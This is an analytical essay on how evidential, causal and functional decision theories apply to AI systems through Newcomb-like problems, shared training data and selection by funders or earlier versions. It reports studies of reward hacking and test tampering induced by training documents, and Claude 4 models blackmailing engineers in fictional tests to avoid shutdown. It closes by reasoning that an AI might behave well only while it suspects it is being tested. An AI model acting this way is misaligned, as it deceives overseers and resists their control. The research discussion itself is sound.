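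An undecided developer in this model first moves towards one-boxing code. As she grows surer, the gap shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the two kinds of code have the same expected value. She stops there, almost certain that she will one-box but, as Skyrms puts it, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Only a developer who was already close to certain of two-boxing ends up at two-boxing. Eells replied by adding pressure to reach a decision. Huttegger objects that impatience isn't part of EDT, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory.

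Huttegger's own change lets the gap shrink as the developer deliberates, whatever she is currently inclined to do. She keeps learning about herself even when the two options are tied, since a tie doesn't mean she has nothing left to learn. She may lean towards one-boxing code at first, but once the gap falls below 0.001 she starts moving towards two-boxing code, and she ends up certain that she will write it. Huttegger shows that this happens in a wide class of models, almost regardless of where the developer starts.

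He points out that the gap only has to shrink enough for her to switch to two-boxing code. With the usual prizes, it has to close almost completely, because reflection must remove all but one part in 800 of the original correlation. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, she would switch once the gap fell just below 0.1. An EDT developer is therefore much more likely to reason her way to two-boxing code when the prizes are closer in size.

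The result also requires what Huttegger calls acting with *integrity*, which means basing one's choice only on one's beliefs, one's desires and a decision rule one considers correct. The gap may remain if the predictor knows the agent better than she knows herself. Lewis objected that some agents lack the necessary self-knowledge. Huttegger answers that he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that CDT also requires things that real people can't always do.

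That answer is reasonable in a dispute between theories, but a software company may fall far short of the best version of either theory. Its code depends on deadlines, compromises and who happened to be at a meeting. An outsider with ten years of records could easily predict the result better than the people making the decisions.

The two firms' developers face the same prizes and may have the same information, so the most likely explanation for their different habits is that they reason differently. Eells dismissed the idea that a common cause could operate through the decision rule, but here it may operate entirely that way. A developer can still screen off the correlation if she knows which rule she follows and knows that the forecaster looked only at that rule.

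### When the forecaster foresaw the deliberation

A developer can reason her way to two-boxing and find that the forecaster predicted it and left the box empty, as happened to the evidential AI in Cavalcanti's company that read its own code. In one version of Huttegger's model, the agent finishes deliberating certain that the million isn't there whatever she does. EDT and CDT then both recommend two-boxing, and a developer who follows either gets $1,000.

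Thinking longer was harmless when the forecaster judged developers by their firm, because that forecast didn't depend on how any one developer thought. If the forecaster instead followed the developer's reasoning, a developer who follows FDT would write one-boxing code even if she had already worked out what was in the box. Neal notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would take only one box when both boxes are transparent. So the self-knowledge that can reverse EDT's advice doesn't change FDT's.

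Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a case in which self-knowledge doesn't help an EDT agent. An honest blackmailer who predicts people accurately writes to a homeowner only if exactly one of two things is true: her house has termites, or she is going to pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay have no termites. An EDT agent therefore pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly and already knows that she will pay. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because paying has no effect on whether the house has termites. A forecaster could send a developer the same kind of letter about a hidden fault in her servers, and reflection wouldn't protect her if she followed EDT.

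Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem also depends on two-boxing being the better choice whatever the forecast was. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* applies his model to a problem in which neither option has this advantage. Death, a reliable predictor, waits for a woman in whichever of two cities he expects her to choose. Surviving is worth 10 to her, and fleeing to the other city subtracts 1. A commercial equivalent would be a rival who forecasts which of two markets a company's AI will enter and enters it first.

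In one natural version of the model, the woman ends her deliberation certain that she will stay or certain that she will flee, depending on her initial beliefs. If Death is equally reliable about both choices, she stays. Under a sophisticated form of CDT, she would instead use a random device that makes her flee with probability 0.474. EDT would match this only if her deliberation happened to take a very particular path. A company whose forecaster is a competitor therefore can't assume that EDT and CDT will agree after careful reflection.

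### Who shaped the developer?

Someone also shaped the developer's dispositions. Suppose the founder of the first firm wrote its design handbook and hired people who liked it, all before the forecaster looked. In the example, a firm with one-boxing habits earns an average of $1,000,100 per project, and a firm with two-boxing habits earns $900. Choosing one-boxing habits therefore causes the founder's firm to earn an average of $999,200 more per project, in the ordinary sense of "causes". A developer who joins after the forecast can add $1,000 by ignoring the handbook, just as the programmers could by ignoring their board's promise of a one-boxing AI.

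But an investor could also have predicted what sort of firm the founder would start, and signed contracts before she hired anyone. The founder then has a Newcomb problem of her own, and so might the teacher who influenced her. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who installs a decision theory in a whole population, but that policy-maker could face the same problem, since a forecaster could have studied them too.

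This regress is harmless for CDT because nobody has to judge the decision before hers in order to judge her own. Each person asks whether her own choice can still affect the forecast, and she can answer without knowing what anyone earlier should have done.

It is mostly harmless for EDT as well. The founder's history matters to the developer only as evidence about the forecast. If she already knows the forecaster's method and her firm's reputation, it adds nothing. If she doesn't, the founder's history may help her guess the forecast, and the teacher's history may help a little more. This is ordinary evidence gathering, and she can stop when more evidence is unlikely to change her decision.

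FDT is harder to apply, because its answer depends on whose reasoning the forecaster modelled. If the founder, the developer and the AI would all decide by the same procedure, a forecaster who computed that procedure has modelled all three, and they should all favour one-boxing. If they reason differently, only the one whose reasoning the forecaster modelled has this reason to one-box. A forecaster who thought loosely about "what a company like this would do" may not have modelled any of them in particular.

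The chain has an uncomfortable consequence for causal reasoners, because if the forecast was made before anyone with a say in the code was born, none of them has a causal reason to write one-boxing code. A forecaster who knows that the whole industry reasons causally will leave every opaque box empty, and every project will earn $1,000. A causal decision theorist can fairly reply that none of these people ever had the chance to do better. Someone who follows FDT would answer that they did have that chance, if the forecaster made the prediction by working through their reasoning.

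### What should the finished AI do?

The developer chooses what to build, but the AI may later have to make its own choice, with more information than she had. Suppose it learns that the forecast was about its developer, and it has read the forecaster's method and its firm's record. In the two-firm example, it then knows what is in the box.

| | Developer who doesn't know the forecast | AI that has worked out the forecast |
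|---|---|---|
| CDT | Write two-boxing code | Take both boxes |
| EDT | Write one-boxing code | Take both boxes |
| FDT | Write one-boxing code if the forecaster modelled her reasoning | Take one box if the forecaster also worked out the AI's decision |

A CDT developer and a CDT AI both favor two-boxing, since the forecast was made before either of them decided. An EDT developer and an EDT AI can disagree. One-boxing looks $799,000 better to the developer when she writes the code, but two-boxing looks $1,000 better to the AI once it opens the records. If she expects it to find the records, giving it EDT amounts to writing two-boxing code, which is evidence that the box is empty. She would rather give it a fixed rule to take one box and ignore its own history.

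Reading its own code can also leave an EDT agent unable to compare its options. Soares and Fallenstein point out that EDT evaluates an act by supposing that the agent performs it, and that probabilities conditional on an impossible event are undefined. If an AI is certain from its code that it will take one box, the expected value of taking two is therefore undefined. A programmer can avoid this by keeping the AI slightly uncertain about what it will do, but Soares and Fallenstein find that unsatisfactory because the remaining uncertainty may bring in correlations that have nothing to do with the choice. For example, if the AI did take both boxes, the most likely explanation might be a hardware fault.

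FDT can also recommend different choices to the developer and her AI. Suppose the forecaster worked through the developer's reasoning and concluded that she would write a one-line rule to take one box. FDT then gives her a reason to write that rule. If she instead installs FDT and lets the AI decide, the AI may notice that the forecaster modelled her without considering how an FDT agent would decide, and so take both boxes. But a forecaster who expected her to install FDT would have had to work out what FDT recommends in order to predict how many boxes the AI would take. That forecaster modelled the AI's decision as well as the developer's, so the AI would take one box.

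## Are patterns inherited from training data lesion-like?

A data set can link an AI's choices to facts that no forecaster influenced. In the hospital records from the opening example, doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already dying. Suppose the records cover 100 severely ill patients and 100 mildly ill ones, and doctors gave the drug to 90 of the severe cases and 10 of the mild ones. The drug cuts the death rate from 80% to 60% in severe cases and from 10% to 0% in mild ones. Then 54 of the 100 patients who got the drug died, compared with 17 of the 100 who didn't. Severity is a common cause of the prescription and the death, so the drug looks deadly in the records even though it lowers the death rate in both groups.

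An AI would withhold the drug if it treated its own prescriptions as evidence of severe illness, as it does the doctors' prescriptions. But if the AI picks patients differently from the doctors, its prescriptions are not evidence of severe illness, and withholding the drug is a mistake even by the standards of EDT. Giving the drug to all 200 patients would lead to 60 deaths, compared with 90 if nobody received it.

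An AI that learned to imitate the doctors is a harder case. It may respond to signs of severity in a patient's notes without being able to report them, so that prescribing the drug really is bad news about the patient. This correlation is as lesion-like as the one in the original smoking lesion problem. An EDT AI might withhold the drug because of it, unless it noticed its inclination to prescribe before acting. CDT and FDT both recommend the drug, since the patient's condition doesn't depend on the AI's choice or on the output of its decision procedure.

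Much the same is true of the behaviour of the people who wrote the data. If an AI learned from the messages of a group of traders, their habits shaped both the messages and the way they treated their partners. If the AI breaks a promise, it gets some evidence that the traders broke theirs, but it can't make them less honest. Other models trained on the same data are a harder case, because their choices may come from the same reasoning as the AI's.

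### Editing one of two models

Suppose two companies train models on the same data, and the models then meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each model cooperates half the time, and the two make the same choice in 90% of pairs. So in 100 pairs, both cooperate in 45, both defect in 45, and they differ in 10.

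A model that cooperates can expect 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while one that defects can expect 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. An EDT model therefore cooperates, as it would whenever the models' choices match more than about 71% (5/7) of the time. A CDT model defects, because defecting earns 2 more if its partner cooperates and 1 more if its partner defects.

Suppose a designer overwrites one model's decision rule after training. Its partner is unchanged and still cooperates half the time, whatever rule she installs.

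| | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model edited | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| One model edited, from that model's side | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The designer has changed one effect of the common cause without changing the cause or its other effect. The regulator did much the same by ordering all developers to install the same rule after the forecast. The match rate drops from 90% to 50%. A designer who cares only about her own model's payoff should make it defect.

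If she could instead edit the data before either company started training, she could train both models to cooperate, which would earn each of them 3, or both to defect, which would earn each of them 1. So the person who prepares the data has a causal reason to favour cooperation, even though the person who fine-tunes one of the finished models has a causal reason to undo it.

The edited model may not know that it was edited. If it still uses EDT, assigns probability e to a designer having overwritten its rule, and knows that edited models also cooperate half the time, it should expect its partner to match its choice with probability 0.9 − 0.4e. Cooperating still has the higher expected payoff under EDT until e reaches about 46%.

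An FDT model's choice would depend on where the match comes from. Let m be the chance that its partner's choice comes from the same decision procedure as its own, and suppose that otherwise the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Cooperating is then better if m is above 3/7, or about 43%. If the shared procedure accounts for the whole match, m is 80% and the model cooperates. If the match comes from something shallower, such as a shared tendency to pick whichever option comes first in the prompt, m may be close to zero and the model defects.

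### Lesions of desire and lesions of the decision rule

Training data can change an AI's preferences or its decision rule, like Neal's two kinds of smoking lesion. Text by people eager to please may give a model a preference for agreeing, while text full of arguments for EDT may teach it to reason as an EDT agent does, whatever its preferences.

The distinction matters mainly to EDT, since the tickle defence needs a desire that the agent can notice. Neal tells a story to make a lesion of the decision rule more believable. In it, people once believed, without good evidence, that smoking and cancer were correlated but that neither caused the other. Everyone wanted to smoke, and some people did, but others reasoned that they had better not. Researchers later found that the correlation had become real. When they randomly assigned people to smoke or not, cancer rates didn't differ. They also interviewed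 smokers and non-smokers and found that both groups had the same beliefs and desires, so only a difference in their decision rules can explain who smokes.

Neal compares this with noticing that the people you consider rational get cancer more often than the people you consider irrational. Few would conclude that they could protect themselves by acting irrationally, and Neal wonders whether the idea is coherent. He also points out that Ahmed seems inconsistent, since Ahmed calls a lesion of the decision rule absurd in the case of smoking but has argued elsewhere that a common cause affecting how people deliberate can defeat the tickle defence in a prisoner's dilemma. Two models with the same training data are much more like the players in a prisoner's dilemma than like the smokers.

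FDT doesn't need the distinction, because Yudkowsky and Soares count even a change of desire as a change of procedure, and the cancer doesn't depend on either procedure's output. By the same reasoning, a model that follows FDT should ignore nearly everything correlated with its choice in its training data, except the results of running its procedure somewhere else.

### Does training break Eells's claim?

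Eells's version of the tickle defence assumes that a common cause can't change a rational agent's decision rule. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* reports that he defended this assumption by appealing to whatever made the agent rational, "his training, genetic make-up, and so on". He thought a rational agent would expect this influence to overwhelm any effect that a common cause, such as the smoking lesion, has on which act she judges correct.

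Neal objects that this works only if everyone involved is perfectly rational and has made no mistake about decision theory. Trying to be rational isn't enough. Whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, many careful people have been wrong about it for decades.

Eells pictured two separate influences, one that makes the agent rational and a weaker one that produces the correlation. AI raises a more basic difficulty because training does both. If two models learned how to decide from the same data set, and learned a mistake from it, there is no stronger influence to correct it.

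Training can even install a decision rule that nobody intended. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) shows this with an agent that tries to maximize its score from an overseer. The overseer stands in for the reward signal in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. Suppose the agent faces a 90% accurate predictor, and the overseer sees which boxes it takes but not the money. Her most accurate estimate of the payoff is $900,000 after one-boxing and $101,000 after two-boxing. If she uses those estimates as scores, the agent will one-box even if it reasons causally, because its choice causes its score. If she scores acts by the CDT formula instead, two-boxing always scores $1,000 more, so the agent two-boxes.

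In this case, an overseer who believes in CDT has to give up either accurate scores or the behaviour she thinks is right. If she sees the money before she gives the score, her formula no longer matters, and the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. Oesterheld leaves open which theory existing learning algorithms follow. But two models trained with the same scoring formula could easily end up with the same rule because of that training, not because the rule is rational.

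Eells's claim therefore doesn't hold for every AI, but his argument can be partly repaired. A model that knows its decision rule, or knows enough about its training, may learn nothing more from its own choice. Suppose half of all pairs train on a friendly data set, which makes each model cooperate 95% of the time, and the rest train on a hostile one, which makes each cooperate 5% of the time. Suppose also that, given the data set, the two models choose independently. They then make the same choice in about 90% of pairs, as in the example above.

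| What the model knows | Cooperating is worth | Defecting is worth |
|---|---|---|
| It trained on the friendly data | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| It trained on the hostile data | 0.15 | 1.20 |

If an EDT model knows which data it was trained on, it defects in both cases, as a CDT model would. The correlation is then lesion-like for EDT as well.

This argument depends heavily on the independence assumption, though. If both models reason through the game in the same way, they will also agree on whatever their data left open. Oesterheld notes that the choices of two copies remain dependent even for an agent that knows their shared code, because the agent can know the program without knowing its output. Models with the same data but different weights (the numbers set in training) fall somewhere between copies and unrelated models. Learning about the data can screen off the models' shared tastes and habits,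 but probably not their shared reasoning, which is a reason to cooperate under both EDT and FDT.

### A correlation that disappears

If training worked so well that every model followed the same theory and had the same accurate beliefs, Eells's claim might be true of them, but hardly any correlation would remain. Neal observes that perfectly rational participants in Newcomb's problem would all choose alike, so there would be no differences for the predictor to predict.

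Sjölander proves that if everyone has correct beliefs, all EDT agents act alike, and so do all CDT agents. A lesion that doesn't change people's decision theories or beliefs can therefore affect who smokes only if some people follow neither theory. This extends Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to the smoking lesion, which concerned a population of only EDT agents.

Part of the puzzle comes from how Sjölander defines the theories. His EDT and CDT agents maximize the average payoff in the population rather than their own, so someone with an unusual love of cigarettes acts like everyone else. He proposes a "personal decision theory", in which people maximize their own expected payoff. If smoking would suit 60% of people, everyone smokes under CDT as he defines it, but only those 60% smoke under personal decision theory. Once people act on their own tastes, a lesion that changes tastes can produce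 a correlation again.

Arbital's example of a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats has the same problem. You meet a cat that a vet has declared free of the parasite, and if you pet it, an observer will think you 10% more likely to be infected already. If everyone follows logical decision theory, everyone pets the cat, and petting is no longer evidence of infection. Giving people different tastes doesn't help, because FDT assumes that an agent knows her own algorithm, so she would already know whatever her tastes reveal. Arbital's workaround is a mixed population of EDT agents and logical decision theorists, in which 20% of the types who pet the cat happen to have the parasite, compared with 10% of the types who don't. The correlation then exists only because people disagree about what to do, as in Neal's lesion of the decision rule.

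The puzzle is a useful check on any claim that AI models are correlated. If all 200 models in the 100 pairs followed one theory with the same accurate beliefs, they would match every time, but there would be no record of what happens to the partner of a model that chooses differently. In the worked example half the models defect, so something must make them differ, perhaps mistaken beliefs, different rules, or random numbers used in training or in producing an answer. If each model draws its own random numbers to make the final choice, that part of the variation is not evidence about its partner. A model that learns of a 90% match therefore has reason to find out what separates cooperators from defectors before it treats its own choice as evidence.

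### When the data contain a forecast

Training data also include many texts about AI, from science fiction to research papers, and some of them predict how AI will behave. If an AI learns from such a prediction, it may come true partly because someone published it. Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem has no arrow from the prediction to the act, and would need one to represent this case.

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports a test of this at the AI company Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents in which Anthropic's AI, Claude, often does this, and another in which it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but didn't demonstrate it. In the largest model, training on the first set raised the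 rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, and training on the second lowered it to 3.5%. In another model, Haiku, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. In each of two smaller models, one of the two shifts did not appear. Realistic further training removed the most harmful effects, such as tampering with the tests that grade a program, and left only weak traces of the others.

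In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned option, which respects the developers' intentions, and one misaligned option. In one question, the model chooses whether to make a successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The questions fell into two groups. The documents added to the training data, about 1% of the total, described AIs in situations like those in the first group, and none matched the second.

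| Text about AI in the training data | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Forecasts of good behaviour worked much better than forecasts of bad behaviour, and only the effect of the good ones carried over to new questions. Further training reduced the gap without closing it. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen the aligned documents still chose misaligned options 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. But the model that had seen extra documents about misaligned AI ended up less misaligned than the ordinary one, so that forecast was not self-fulfilling in the end. These are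 small models answering multiple-choice questions. The documents also explained why the AI acted as it did, so they were arguments and examples as well as forecasts.

Anthropic found signs of the same effect in a much stronger model. Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mostly to gaps in safety training, which left the model relying on expectations about AIs from its original training data. In a related test about sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have.

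A forecaster can often be right without any skill if her forecasts cause what they predict. Suppose documents about one-boxing had effects as large as those that Tice and colleagues measured on the matched questions. A forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish documents predicting that AI will one-box or documents predicting that it will two-box. She fills the opaque box only if she predicted one-boxing. A company then trains a model on her documents. The model one-boxes 91% of the time after training on the first kind and two-boxes 51% of the time after training on the second, so the forecaster is right 71% of the time.

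If the model one-boxes, the box is 65% likely to be full, and if it two-boxes, 15%. With the usual prizes, and no information about which documents the model was trained on, the expected payoff under EDT is $650,000 from one box and $151,000 from two, so an EDT model one-boxes. The forecast is a common cause of the money and the choice, like the lesion. A designer who filtered the documents out of the data would change what the model does without changing what is in the box. CDT recommends taking both boxes. So does FDT, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the model's procedure recommended. FDT would recommend one-boxing only if the forecaster had worked out how the model would decide before she chose what to publish.

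An EDT model might also take both boxes because it remembers its training data. Participants in Newcomb's problem never see the prediction, but this model has read it, and if it can recall which documents were in its data, it knows what is in the box. A forecaster who cared about her record would also stop tossing the coin. She would always publish the one-boxing documents and be right 91% of the time. The box would then always be full, so the model's choice would not be evidence about its contents.

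The link from forecast to behaviour can also be easy to break. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about dispatchers who choose ships' crews according to a charter of rules. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two led to different choices, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. The documents also had a fairly weak effect on their own. For two rules that the later examples didn't cover, they raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, and the gains shrank when the documents described those rules without demonstrating them.

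In conversation, the model trained on the altered examples still discussed and endorsed the charter about as much as the other one did. Two models can therefore describe their values in the same way even though one has had its behaviour overwritten. If the models choose independently, and every choice that breaks the charter counts as a choice for profit, two unaltered models would make the same choice 82% of the time, but an altered and an unaltered model would do so only about 20% of the time. An EDT model in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates only if the match rate is above 71%, and it could badly misjudge that rate if it relied only on what its partner said about itself.

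## What if an AI exists only because of how it was expected to behave?

Training data can change how an AI behaves, but the people who choose which AIs to build or keep can decide whether it exists at all. A funder may pay for a project only if she expects the AI to share its results, and a company may keep a design because earlier versions did well. In these cases, the fact settled in advance is the AI's own existence, which the AI can be quite sure of, whereas it can't see what is in Newcomb's opaque box.

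### Prometheus and Azathoth

*You're in Newcomb's Box*, a 2011 forum post by HonoreDB, describes two cases of this kind. In the first, you may take two boxes holding $100 each, or only Box B. Before you choose, a trustworthy being tells you how you came to exist. A god called Prometheus looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos. He created the ones he guessed would grow into people who take only Box B in this situation, and filed the rest away. His guesses were very good, though not perfect.

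Your choice doesn't affect what is in the boxes, so taking both gets you $200 and taking one gets you $100. But many people one-box in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers usually find the opaque box full. Similarly, Prometheus usually creates people who take only Box B. Someone who would rather exist than not may therefore feel she has a reason to leave $100 behind.

HonoreDB then replaces Prometheus with evolution, nicknamed Azathoth. You exist because your ancestors had children. If you should take one box in the Prometheus case, it seems you should also have as many descendants as possible, even if that means cheating or killing. HonoreDB finds this repugnant and asks readers to refute it.

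One commenter gave a more personal example, in which your parents had you only because they were 99.9% certain that you would support the Boston Celtics. If the argument were sound and you valued your existence, you would have to support the team even if you hated it.

### Before and after creation

Suppose Prometheus is 99% accurate and existence has no value in itself, so never existing counts as $0. A one-boxer's blueprint has a 99% chance of becoming a person with $100, so a policy of one-boxing is worth $99 before Prometheus decides. A two-boxer's blueprint has a 1% chance of becoming a person with $200, so a policy of two-boxing is worth $2. But an agent that already knows it exists is choosing between $100 and $200.

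| | Judged before creation | Judged by an agent that knows it exists |
|---|---|---|
| One-box, existence worth nothing in itself | $99 | $100 |
| Two-box, existence worth nothing in itself | $2 | $200 |
| One-box, existence worth $1,000,000 | $990,099 | $1,000,100 |
| Two-box, existence worth $1,000,000 | $10,002 | $1,000,200 |

An *updateless* agent ranks policies from the earlier standpoint, whatever it has learned since. An agent that uses everything it now knows would rely on the right-hand column. In MacDermott and colleagues' formulas, CDT and EDT condition on what the agent has observed, while FDT does not. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which you can see the million, which is there only if the predictor expected you to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it. CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes, and FDT recommends taking one. They attribute FDT's answer to its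 updatelessness and not to its logical notion of causation, since an updateless version of CDT would also recommend taking one box.

Valuing existence makes no difference to an agent that knows it exists, because it adds the same amount to the value of each choice. The more an updateless agent values existence, the more money it will give up for a policy under which it probably exists. If it places no value on existence itself, it leaves the other box behind unless that box holds more than $9,800. If it values existence at $1,000,000, the other box would have to hold about $98 million. It would take both $100 boxes only if its life were bad enough to be worth less than about −$99, because it would then prefer a policy under which it probably never existed.

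These figures also depend on the assumption that nobody replaces a rejected candidate. One commenter pointed out that a completely impartial AI wouldn't mind never having existed if someone equally happy existed instead. Suppose Prometheus replaces each rejected candidate with a person who gets $100, and the agent cares about that person as much as about itself. From the earlier standpoint, one-boxing is then worth $100 and two-boxing is worth $101, so even an updateless agent takes both boxes. Funders who turn down one AI project often fund another, so this case may be more realistic.

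Living two-boxers are also richer than living one-boxers, the reverse of Newcomb's problem. If half the blueprints were of each type, there would be 99 one-boxers with $100 for each two-boxer with $200. One-boxers do better on average only if the average includes candidates who never existed.

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) argues that an agent that exists needn't care about that average if it never occupied the earlier standpoint. On this view, an agent that can commit itself beforehand should do so, but when deciding now, it has no reason to act as though it still didn't know how things turned out. Someone who simply believes that policies should be best from the earlier standpoint will disagree, and the post acknowledges that its arguments can't prove her wrong.

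The people Prometheus created couldn't have committed to a choice before they existed, because blueprints can't deliberate, but an AI's designer may have had the chance to commit on its behalf. If the selector is going to examine the finished code, even a CDT designer will make the AI take one box. Whether the AI itself is updateless matters when nobody has already settled its choice.

### Is evolution like the smoking lesion?

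One commenter replied to HonoreDB that the evolution case has the same structure as the smoking lesion, but Newcomb's problem does not. The table is based on that reply, with the last two rows added to complete the comparison.

| Smoking lesion | Evolution |
|---|---|
| Smoking | Acting well in defiance of evolved drives |
| Not smoking | Giving in to those drives and having as many children as possible |
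| Having the lesion | Carrying genes that favour acting well |
| Not having the lesion | Carrying genes that favour selfish behaviour |
| Getting cancer | Never coming to exist |
| The pleasure of smoking | The value of acting well |

On this view, any theory that recommends both one-boxing and smoking avoids HonoreDB's trap. FDT recommends both, and CDT also avoids the trap. An EDT agent should worry even less about evolution than about the lesion. The smoker doesn't know whether she will get cancer, so choosing to smoke can be evidence that she will. A person deciding whether to have children already knows that she exists, so no choice of hers can be evidence that she doesn't.

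Another commenter thought the comparison with smoking failed. The lesion gives people an urge, and once they have noticed it, their decision gives them no further evidence about whether they have the lesion. Genes may act on the whole process of deciding whether to have children, which would make the case more like Newcomb's problem. Suppose a gene G makes people decide against having children. If your ancestors had G, they would have decided against it too, and you wouldn't exist. The commenter concluded that if you think of yourself as determining the output of the process that G shapes, your decision bears on theirs.

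The reply was that the ancestors who carried G did have children. An inherited gene can't always have prevented its carriers from having children, and if G does so only sometimes, a carrier today can remain childless even though her ancestors didn't. A new mutation could have a stronger effect, but her ancestors' behaviour would then be no evidence about it. A gene that acts on the whole decision is a lesion of the decision rule, and CDT and FDT still recommend smoking in that case. To make evolution Newcomb-like, the objector would have to show that an ancestor went through the same reasoning as you, which is a much stronger claim than that you share a gene.

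Several commenters doubted that any ancestor had done so, since none had heard of HonoreDB's argument. Soares, in *notes on can you control the past*, likewise accepts that a simple decision procedure may have existed before you, but not that your whole self did. Another commenter added that you have less of this sort of control as you learn more. For example, your vote is evidence about how similar people will vote only to the extent that you don't already know what they will do.

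### Foresight and record

Prometheus used a prediction of what the candidate would do, which is *selection by foresight*. Evolution is an example of *selection by record*, which depends on what an agent's ancestors or earlier versions did. One commenter objected to HonoreDB that evolution doesn't model you or contain any computation similar to yours, so there is nothing for your decision to change, even logically. Childless people are also common, and in many species most individuals die without offspring, so failing to reproduce is hardly evidence that you don't exist.

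HonoreDB wasn't convinced that the distinction matters, and suggested an intermediate case. Suppose that instead of forecasting your choice, the predictor in Newcomb's problem finds the past player who most reminds him of you, and fills your opaque box only if that player took one box.

If people match their most similar predecessor 95% of the time, an EDT agent expects $950,000 from one-boxing and $51,000 from two-boxing, the same as with a predictor who is right 95% of the time, so she takes one box. A CDT agent takes both. An FDT agent counts the match only to the extent that it comes from shared reasoning.

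Now suppose the past player's choice determines whether you exist, and each of the two boxes holds $100. Since you exist, he must have taken one box. You learn nothing more about him from your own choice, so an EDT agent takes both boxes, as does a CDT agent. Similarly, a commenter pointed out that you may be 95% likely to choose as your parents did, but you already know what they chose.

An FDT agent doesn't condition on existing, so the match still matters to it. Let m be the chance that the past player's choice came from the agent's own procedure, and suppose he was otherwise equally likely to take one box or two. One-boxing is then worth $100 × (1 + m)/2 and two-boxing $200 × (1 − m)/2, so one-boxing is better if m is above 1/3. If the agent also values its existence at $1,000,000, m only has to be above about 1/20,000. An FDT agent that badly wants to have existed will therefore defer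 even to a selector who probably knew nothing about how it reasons.

FDT's advice depends less on whether a correlation comes from foresight or a record than on whether it comes from the agent's own reasoning. If Prometheus relied on a gene for greed that he saw in the blueprint, one commenter noted, the logic of the smoking lesion would recommend taking both boxes. A record, on the other hand, can contain the agent's own reasoning, as in Schwarz's example of a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows that children would make his life miserable, but he still values existing. He believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so FDT tells him to have them. Schwarz objects that in this case FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents.

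*Defending Functional Decision Theory* values life in the example at $1,000,000 without children and $100,000 with them, and assumes that father and son make the same choice 99% of the time. Having children is then worth $99,000 to the FDT agent, and not having them is worth $10,000. The post calls Schwarz's comparison unfair because the father ran FDT whichever theory the son follows. If the father instead ran the same procedure as the son, CDT sons would almost never exist. A commenter objected, "you already exist!", and argued that the post must assume people should care about how many possible worlds contain them. The commenter seems right. In the fairer version, FDT produces more sons, but they are still miserable.

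### Funders and earlier versions

Suppose a foundation funds a medical-research AI because it expects the AI to publish its discoveries instead of selling them. The foundation has paid in full and can't get its money back. The AI could now earn twice as much for its goals by selling, and nobody will hold this against it or its successors. The table extends MacDermott and colleagues' definitions to this case. It assumes that the foundation's evidence was reliable, that the AI values having come to exist, and that there would have been no equally good replacement for it.

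| What the foundation relied on | CDT or EDT | Updateless CDT | Updateless EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test of the finished AI | Sell | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| Working out the AI's decision before anyone wrote the code | Sell | Sell | Publish | Publish |
| The developers' habits | Sell | Sell | Publish | Sell |
| An earlier version with the same procedure, which faced the same choice | Sell | Sell | Publish | Publish |
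| An earlier version that reasoned differently | Sell | Sell | Publish | Sell |

CDT and EDT recommend selling in every case, because the AI knows it has been funded. Updateless CDT recommends publishing only when the AI's own code physically influenced the foundation. The code can't have physically influenced a foundation that decided before design time, so in that case an AI needs both updatelessness and a logical notion of dependence to have a reason to publish. Updateless EDT counts any correlation between the AI's policy and its funding, even one that comes from the developers' habits. It is the one theory in the table for which HonoreDB's argument about evolution would be a serious problem.

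The rows on earlier versions show how AI differs from human evolution. People reason differently from their parents and face different choices, but a company may leave an AI's decision module unchanged from one version to the next and give each version nearly the same task. If the company kept the design because version 3 turned down a certain kind of risky trade, and version 4 now faces the same trade, version 4 is much more like Schwarz's son than like a descendant of early humans. If the company replaced the module, or if version 3 never faced such a trade, version 3's record doesn't bear on version 4's choice in this way. Version 4 may still have an ordinary causal reason to behave well, because its record will influence whether the company builds version 5.

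An AI also might not know whether the selection is over. HonoreDB's commenters noted that if Prometheus predicted people by simulating them, you might be one of his simulations, and he might not have created you yet. Developers test AI systems in simulated environments before release. Suppose passing such a test secures an existence worth $1,000,000 to the AI, and misbehaving after release earns it an extra $100. Even a CDT agent would behave well if it thought there was more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance that it was still being tested. It would lose this reason to behave well once it had good evidence that it had been released.

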